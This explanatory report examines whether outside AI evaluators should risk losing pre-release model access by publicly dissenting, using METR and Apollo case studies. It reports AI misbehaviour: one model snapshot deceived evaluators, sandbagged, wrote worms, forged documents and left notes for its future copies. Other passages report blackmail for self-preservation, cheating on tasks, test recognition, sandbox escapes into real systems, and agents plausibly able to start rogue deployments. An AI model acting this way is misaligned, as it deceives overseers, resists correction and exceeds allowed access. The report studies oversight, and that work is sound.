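# Keeping access to unreleased AI models or dissenting in public: the choice facing outside evaluators

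## How outside testing works and what a public dissent puts at risk

Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before releasing a new model, these developers often let outside evaluators test it. The evaluators are nonprofits, companies and government institutes that look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who give the model its instructions. Developers mostly give them access voluntarily.

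An outside evaluator may conclude that a model is not safe enough to release, or that the developer's argument for its safety does not hold. Saying so in public, which this report calls public dissent, may persuade the developer to wait, or at least warn everyone else. But it may also make the developer slower to share its next model, and much of the evaluator's later work depends on access before release.

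### The evaluators and what they receive

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to whole research projects. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research mainly studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that nobody gave it. Irregular focuses on hacking ability and SecureBio on biological risks. Two governments also run testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper that Google supported. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers, and its mandate has centred on national security since 2025.

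The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has a few hundred full-time staff worldwide, and puts METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. The British institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

Developers give these organisations some combination of a model, time to test it, non-public information, and free computing. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards). METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its coding agent, answered a questionnaire about risk, and described incidents it had seen inside the company.

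METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses many free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. METR's founder, Barnes, listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, and added that several developers provide it even when no evaluation is under way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies resources by who can take them away. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it runs, but a provider's credits as only partly so. A dispute over one model could therefore also affect an evaluator's ordinary research.

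### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model by training it further on data they choose. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and alter all of the model's internal states. Charnock and colleagues count a raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box, so two reports that use the same label may describe quite different tests.

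An embedded assessment covers more than the model. Evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work on its premises. In a project published in March 2026, METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR staff also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring systems in a project published that October.

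Deeper access has become more valuable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on o3, run jointly with OpenAI, in which researchers removed the passages of the model's reasoning where it speculated about being in a test. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator with black-box access cannot make that edit and would have seen only the lower rate. Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unstated test recognition in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model put that recognition into words.

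Early outside testers had far less access. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 and ran a similar pilot on Anthropic's Claude. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR later explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that neither exercise should be considered an audit, because both took place under non-disclosure agreements and METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Access had improved little by the following year. The 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found only one recent case of a developer giving an evaluator pre-release access, when Google DeepMind shared Gemini models with the British institute. DeepMind shared only versions with safety training and did not allow fine-tuning.

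### How long evaluators have

Access became more common after that, but the access periods stayed short. Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The table shows some of the durations that miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

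| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | access four weeks ahead, three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | access 7 days ahead |
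| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | a one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Of these, only GPT-5 came near the European figure. The list is incomplete because many developers never disclose how long a test lasted, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked it. Still, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, contains similar accounts from testers. Some said they now had days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage cap before they finish.

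Developers have reasons for these limits that are unrelated to criticism, mainly security. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can read a model's word probabilities can use them to work out parts of its design, and that a dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack with a version of the model that never refuses requests. Supervising a test also takes staff time, and a long test can delay a release. The model may change so much over 20 business days that the developer never releases the version the evaluator studied.

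Two incidents in 2026 partly supported the security worry. OpenAI reported that in July one of its models acted on real accounts and services outside a hacking exercise it was attempting at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can address part of this worry themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which limit who knows about a given piece of access, even within METR. Charnock and colleagues think practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, could probably address most of the rest.

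### Ways to object, and ways to lose access

An evaluator's mildest option is to object privately. It tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to fix the problem before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding safety issues that developers then addressed in this way. If the developer overrules the objection, the public may never hear of it.

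An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, or publish a critical finding and leave the conclusion to readers. METR published such a finding about GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating also prevented a reliable estimate of the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR still concluded that the model fell short of the critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework, and it did not object to the release.

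Full public dissent starts when the evaluator says that the safety argument, the testing behind it, or the decision to release is inadequate. Its extreme form is a public call for the developer to hold a model back. The risk of losing access probably grows along this scale, since a verdict threatens a launch date more directly than a measurement does. But this is a guess, and a single embarrassing test result may do a developer more commercial harm than written criticism.

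A developer that resents criticism can retaliate without banning the critic. It can send the next model three days before launch instead of the previous three weeks, or allow only ordinary queries where it once showed the chain of thought. It can also remove more from the evaluator's report. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it altered no conclusion as a result, but OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Or the developer can switch to a more accommodating evaluator, so that its announcements can still mention outside testing.

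All of these also happen for ordinary reasons. The British institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and a crowded release calendar, rather than ill will, could explain that. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*), and outsiders again had to guess why. An evaluator whose access shrinks after it criticises a developer often cannot tell whether the criticism was the cause, and a researcher trying to count cases of retaliation has the same difficulty.

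Evaluators may hold back criticism even if no company retaliates. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators "may face implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures" that could endanger later access. They added that the prospect of a media backlash could lead evaluators to soften critical conclusions. Their view deserves some weight because staff of METR, Apollo and other evaluators helped write the paper, but it is informed opinion. They give no example of a softened conclusion, and they explain that they relied on their own experience where published sources were lacking. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios more bluntly that because companies share their models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing windows and limited connections to the same dependence.

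### A simple model of the choice

Simple arithmetic helps separate the points people disagree about. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to dissent over one release. Let D be the value of speaking now, which is the chance that speaking changes the developer's decision multiplied by the harm avoided if it does. Let q be the amount by which speaking raises the chance that the evaluator loses access. Let A be the value of one future round of access, meaning the good the evaluator would do by testing one later model.

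Future rounds count for less than present ones. The developer might end the arrangement anyway, the evaluator might run out of money, and help that comes sooner is usually worth more. So let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight given to each successive round. The next round is then worth A × d today, the one after it A × d², and so on. Added up without end, these come to A × d/(1 − d). Dissent puts that whole sum at risk with probability q, so speaking is the better choice when

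D > q × A × d/(1 − d).

Suppose, for illustration, that q = 0.3, A = 10 and d = 0.8. Then d/(1 − d) is 4, all future access is worth 40, and a 30% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 12. Speaking is worthwhile only if D exceeds 12, which is more than the value of a round of access. If the evaluator thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of changing the developer's mind, the harm at stake has to exceed 120.

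The threshold depends heavily on d, falling to 3 at d = 0.5 and rising to 27 at d = 0.9. By this calculation, an evaluator that expects to test models for many years has much more reason to stay silent than one that doubts the arrangement will last.

Another assumption of the model is that lost access never comes back. If the developer instead shuts the evaluator out for two rounds and then restores access, the threshold is about 4.3 with the original numbers. A 60% chance of losing half the value of every future round produces the same expected loss, 12, as a 30% chance of losing all of it. Quiet reductions in time or depth can therefore deter dissent as effectively as a ban if they are likely enough.

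A is also ambiguous because it could mean what the evaluator loses or what the public loses. If the developer switches to another evaluator that is equally skilled and frank, the first one loses but the public hardly does. If the replacement is more accommodating, the public may lose nearly all of A. An evaluator that cares about safety should count the public loss, but it also has salaries to pay and can easily mistake its own loss for the public's.

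### Why the value of access depends on being willing to dissent

So far A has been a fixed number, which is the weakest part of the model. Access is useful because it lets the evaluator get problems fixed in private and inform people outside the company. The second benefit depends on what readers believe the evaluator would have said if it had found something bad.

Suppose readers put the chance that a release is inadequate at 20%, and one evaluator publicly dissents from 80% of inadequate releases and never from adequate ones. When that evaluator doesn't dissent, readers can lower their estimate to just under 5%. If a second, equally skilled evaluator never dissents whatever it finds, its silence leaves the estimate at 20%. The second evaluator keeps its access, but that access is much less useful to the public.

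Outside testing still has some value when the evaluator never dissents in public. Evaluators publish measurements as well as verdicts, and readers can learn from METR's figures on cheating whether or not METR would ever oppose a release. Private reports can also lead to repairs, since a developer has its own reasons to want a dangerous fault found early. But a developer that knows an evaluator will never speak publicly can ignore an unwelcome private objection with little consequence.

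A may also grow over time. *Model access for third-parties* argues that the gap between the models employees can use and those available to outsiders may widen, and that closing it should be among the outside safety community's top priorities. If the next round of access is worth 10 and each later round is worth 10% more than the one before, the threshold in the example rises from 12 to 20. But the dangers of a bad release may also grow, which would raise D.

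### The case for silence and the case for speaking

The best argument for staying quiet is that a single dissent would probably achieve little and could damage a useful working relationship. An evaluator that receives a model a week before launch reaches its conclusions after the developer has settled its plans, and it has so little time that those conclusions may be wrong. If it raised a mistaken alarm, it would lose credibility as well as access. It would also put at risk a relationship in which the developer volunteers awkward facts. METR regarded OpenAI's sharing of internal incidents as a good sign about the company's safety practices, and OpenAI might well share fewer of them with an evaluator it expected to denounce its next release. Staying quiet also misleads fewer people when the evaluator doesn't claim to provide oversight. METR told readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6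 Sol as formal oversight, and said that it supported trying out methods of outside testing without the extra friction that formal oversight would bring.

The best argument for speaking is that the reasoning for silence applies every time. Another model is always coming, and if access keeps gaining value, the next round will always seem too important to lose. An evaluator that uses the formula to decide each case may find that it has never dissented, even though it never chose a policy of silence. Meanwhile, developers cite the evaluator to support their own findings. In the document that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic supported its finding of low risk from automated AI research by noting that METR's outside testing was consistent with it. This reassures readers only if they believe METR would have said otherwise had the evidence pointed the other way. Developers therefore have a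 reason to tolerate critics, because praise is worth more from an evaluator that sometimes objects, and q may be lower than evaluators fear. That reason is weaker if customers and officials cannot tell a frank evaluator from an accommodating one.

Silence is a better choice for one evaluator considering one release than for an evaluator deciding what sort of evaluator to be. How much better depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Nobody has published an estimate of q, which would require comparing what happened to evaluators after critical and uncritical reports. That is hard in a field with perhaps a dozen organisations and mostly confidential contracts. Nobody has counted how often an evaluator's objection, private or public, delayed a release or changed its terms, so the first half of D is guesswork. The value of a round of access is also poorly known, because developers rarely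 disclose which faults outsiders found and how serious those faults would have been. Only the length of access is publicly documented to much extent, and even there OpenAI and METR give different figures for the same test of o3.

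## Two published disagreements and what followed

Two disagreements with Anthropic offer some evidence of how dissent affects an evaluator. In 2025 Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. In May 2026 METR wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic kept working with both, so evaluators may overestimate how much speaking up would harm them, though both disagreements were milder than they sound.

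### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, for signs that it would sabotage its developers. The public account of this work comes from the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. Apollo tested the snapshot in invented scenarios, most of which included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost".

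The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. It sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also underperform on purpose if it found out during a test that a high score would stop its deployment.

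Apollo objected to the snapshot because of how often it schemed, and advised against "deploying this model either internally or externally", that is, to Anthropic's own staff or to customers. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. The snapshot's schemes would probably have failed in practice, and it was less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI systems.

Anthropic published the advice itself by quoting Apollo's summary at length in the system card, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days after the release. Anthropic also accepted much of the criticism. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour in the snapshot, and it called the increase in this behaviour over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions. Anthropic had accidentally left out of training the only dataset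 of its kind that included such instructions. It restored the dataset, made several other changes and released a later version of the model. But it added that Apollo had never tested the snapshot with an ordinary prompt, and that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk hard to judge.

At release, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It relied on its own automated audits of similar scenarios and concluded from them that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. It also wrote in the system card that the finished model still took extreme steps to preserve itself, such as blackmail, rarely but more often than earlier models. Readers had no independent way to check whether the fixes had resolved Apollo's objection. The obvious check was for Apollo to rerun its tests, and Anthropic did not explain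 in the card why this wasn't done.

It is also unclear how much the advice achieved, because Anthropic already knew about the fault and might have fixed it anyway. Apollo added an outside second opinion, in much blunter language than Anthropic was using about its own model.

Apollo kept at least some of its access. It later worked on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but declined to give a verdict on that model. However, Apollo had never really faced the choice between access and dissent, because it had advised a client about a version that the client did not release, and the client decided to publish the advice.

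### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's disagreement came out of a longer series of reviews. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for possible future duties under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing dangerous models. They released METR's review alongside it.

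METR had received unredacted drafts, an internal Anthropic review, sample test data and answers from key employees. Much of its criticism never appeared in public because Anthropic acted on it first. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but its main remaining concern was that Claude Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without stating them in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read them.

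In March 2026 METR was somewhat more critical of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and pointed to some mild misbehaviour those tests had missed. It again accepted the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

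The review of 8 May 2026 dealt with a different danger, that a model might automate research and development and so speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Most of its autonomy tests were no longer informative because the models did too well on them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

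The most serious problem with the survey was its range of answers. As METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains, the lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage.

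METR also found the survey's wording slightly leading. The title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's policy that calls for stronger safeguards, and the introduction told employees that the survey was a main input for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do. It considered both the wording and the small number of respondents minor issues.

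Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had in effect counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

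METR rated the follow-up itself a minor issue because it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. That rating seems lenient, since nearly a third of the sample had not called the threshold unlikely before the follow-up, and nobody remained on record as disagreeing afterwards.

Two other objections would have stood even if the survey had been perfect. First, METR's earlier experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. Second, Anthropic had asked only whether the model could automate research completely, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for the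 other fields.

Despite its objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It graded none of the objections "critical", which it reserved for problems that would make it reject a key conclusion. It based its agreement largely on evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

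### Why METR published two versions

METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions, one assessing the risk report as it then stood and the other assessing it as METR expected Anthropic to revise it.

METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee had never directly answered the crucial question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, as in the survey. METR therefore dropped one significant and one minor issue from its updated review, though it did not say that Anthropic had formally promised the changes. Both revisions would correct Anthropic's description of the survey. They would not change the answer options, the five follow-up conversations or the gap in the argument about partial automation.

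METR recommended the original version to readers because it covered the report as METR had received it. It had done the same in March with the sabotage report. Without the original, the public would never learn when a developer had corrected an error only because an outsider pointed it out in a draft review. The October review shows how much can disappear this way, since METR disclosed how many issues its earlier draft had contained, but readers could see only those that remained.

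Under its non-disclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review and veto publication of either version, but it did neither. It had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable.

### Access after the May review

METR continued to work with Anthropic, in some respects more closely than before. The table gives the dates, taken from METR's list of updates, and what Anthropic provided each time.

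| Published | METR's work | What Anthropic provided |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Review of the pilot sabotage report | Unredacted drafts, test data, staff interviews |
| 12 March 2026 | Review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials |
| 26 March 2026 | Test of systems for monitoring AI agents | Three weeks with some of its internal systems |
| 8 May 2026 | Review of the section on automated research | A non-public supplement and a shared chat channel with staff |
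| 22 September 2026 | Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model before release |
| 20 October 2026 | Review of the section on misalignment in the August risk report | The internal version of the report |
| 5 November 2026 | Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and a review of the matching section of the August report | Extensive internal data and staff interviews |

The Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation came four and a half months after the May review. METR lists it as a partnership with the developer. The previous partnership evaluation of a Claude model on the list was of Claude 3.7, in April 2025, though METR may have run tests in between without publishing a report. There is no sign here that the developer denied METR access because of its criticism.

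On 15 October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It also mentioned METR's reviews of its risk reports over the past year. The criticism didn't necessarily earn METR this access. In September Anthropic had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment, and it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It needed somebody to do the work, and few organisations were as well prepared as METR. This scarcity may protect METR less as the field grows. In the same announcement Anthropic named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with several others.

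*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report, without the new access, because METR had taken on the review before the announcement. Anthropic again had a veto and again did not use it.

On 5 November METR disagreed with Anthropic again, this time on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further about a related threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic would reach that threshold when AI had made progress in capabilities twice as fast as its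 best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and Cotra thought it already looked crossed. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted findings. Anthropic's position was close to hers, since it had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

The May objection about partial automation looks more important in light of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined acceleration short of full automation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to his summary, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and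 attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but left METR free to state its main conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. A developer can thus gain some credit by giving a critic access, even when the findings are alarming.

It is too early to know whether the November disagreement will affect METR's access. The May review is the better test because several months have passed since, and METR's access increased over that time.

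### How much the two cases prove

These two cases suggest that an evaluator could publish detailed criticism of an Anthropic safety argument, agree with its conclusion, and keep its access. They are weaker evidence that dissent in general carries little risk, because neither Apollo nor METR campaigned against a finished product. Apollo's advice concerned a snapshot, METR published its May review about three months after Claude Opus 4.6 had gone on sale, and no launch depended on the advice or the review.

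The timing also made METR's position easier because months of public use had supplied much of the evidence that let it accept Anthropic's conclusion. Before release, METR would have had only its own tests and what Anthropic showed it. It wrote that without the external evidence it would have asked for much more information, and might have classed some of its objections as critical if the answers had not reassured it. A developer a week from launch might have taken such requests and objections very differently. The case doesn't show how Anthropic would have reacted, because the model was already public by May.

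Anthropic had also asked for these reviews. It was rehearsing a procedure in which outsiders check its reasoning, and the rehearsal would have been less convincing if a reviewer had found nothing wrong. A company that had let an evaluator in reluctantly, or under government pressure, might react differently to the same criticism. Both cases involve the same developer, so they don't show how widely its tolerance is shared.

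Two cases would be few even without these complications. The previous section's arithmetic used a 30% chance of losing access after speaking out. If that figure were right and nothing else threatened their access, the evaluators in both cases would still have kept it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). It would take nine independent cases, all with access kept, to bring that probability below 5%. Counting each of METR's critical reviews separately adds little evidence, because they involve the same two organisations and often the same people.

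More cases would not remove the problem of selection. Suppose evaluators have ten objections they could make in public. Five carry a 5% chance each of losing access, and the other five carry a 60% chance each, an average of 32.5%. If the evaluators can tell which is which and voice only the five safer ones, there is a 77% chance that nobody loses access. An observer would then see five critics who had all kept their access and might decide that the risk was close to zero, even though the evaluators who kept quiet had good reason to fear losing theirs.

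The developer may also influence which objections appear. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 included a note on independence that disclosed OpenAI's review of the text. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with the company. He said that these removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in 2026, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not interfere with conclusions about risk. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic used their review powers to suppress a disagreement. But a developer that can block a report has less need to punish the evaluator afterwards. The published disagreements are therefore those that an evaluator was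 willing to make and, where it needed permission, that the developer approved.

Neither case is an example of a developer cutting off an AI evaluator because of criticism. One documented example would tell us more than either of these cases. It may have happened elsewhere, and outsiders could easily have missed it. At the strictest level of the confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with and when the evaluation will take place, and they refer to the model by a codename. If a developer cancelled such a project after a critical report, most of METR's own staff might not know that the project had existed.

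## Who decides what evaluators may publish

A developer's power to block an evaluator's report comes from their contract, and in 2026 evaluators and developers argued over what these contracts should say. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR also worked under agreements that gave developers no such power. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised evaluators more freedom. The agreements that followed mostly let evaluators state their conclusions, but developers kept control of much of the evidence.

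### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them had the right to approve it. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

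After METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It told them the draft was a notice, not a request for approval, but made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had two ways to limit what the public learned. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note. A company could also leave the project for any reason any time before it approved its disclosures, and METR had agreed to let it leave silently. A company could therefore have read METR's private findings about it and then withdrawn. Readers can't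 tell whether any company started the project besides the four that stayed to the end.

METR was unusually open about its own restraint. It wrote that it offered the silent exit partly because it depends on good working relationships with companies. It also set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Brundage and colleagues had warned of this kind of pressure in January without giving an example, and METR's account is a mild one. The missing comparisons seem a greater loss than the omitted claims, since any careful author would cut a claim she couldn't defend, but a regulator or a customer would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

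### The investigation at OpenAI

In July and August, METR spent six days at OpenAI with Redwood Research, a fellow nonprofit that studies how to safely use AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The two groups were investigating the behavior of OpenAI models that had escaped the closed environment they were supposed to run in and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

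OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement, which gave it discretion over almost everything the investigators learned inside the company. The public would still learn that the investigation had happened and roughly what it covered. A company in the Frontier Risk Report could have prevented such disclosure by leaving. OpenAI probably had little to gain from hiding the investigation, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

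The limits on access may have mattered as much as the limits on publication, because an evaluator with complete freedom to publish would still have had gaps in its report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

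### The September pledges and Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. He said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge about access on 12 September. Within days of Amodei's statement, OpenAI also said assessors should have "editorial independence".

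These promises went further than the industry's existing practice. Charnock and colleagues count only two earlier embedded assessments, the Hugging Face investigation and METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March, for which METR supplied one staff member. But Amodei referred to "key findings", which can be made public while the evidence for them stays confidential. At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges and warned that their effect would depend heavily on how companies carried them out.

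Anthropic's first choice of evaluator under the new policy was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work, whereas METR takes no payment for its assessments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The day before Stanciuc's article, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), whose conditions include full editorial control.

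### The Reuters report and Anthropic's reply

On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

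Two anonymous accounts of an unfinished negotiation are limited evidence, because people often ask for more than they expect to get and the sources may have had an interest in the outcome. But the companies' replies confirmed part of these accounts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new firms until those firms have learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

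Anthropic's policy for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Checking a new firm's draft for errors makes sense because the firm could easily misread an unfamiliar system, but Anthropic can point out errors without having the power to withhold approval. The policy also gives the least freedom to the evaluators that probably have the weakest reputations and most need Anthropic's goodwill.

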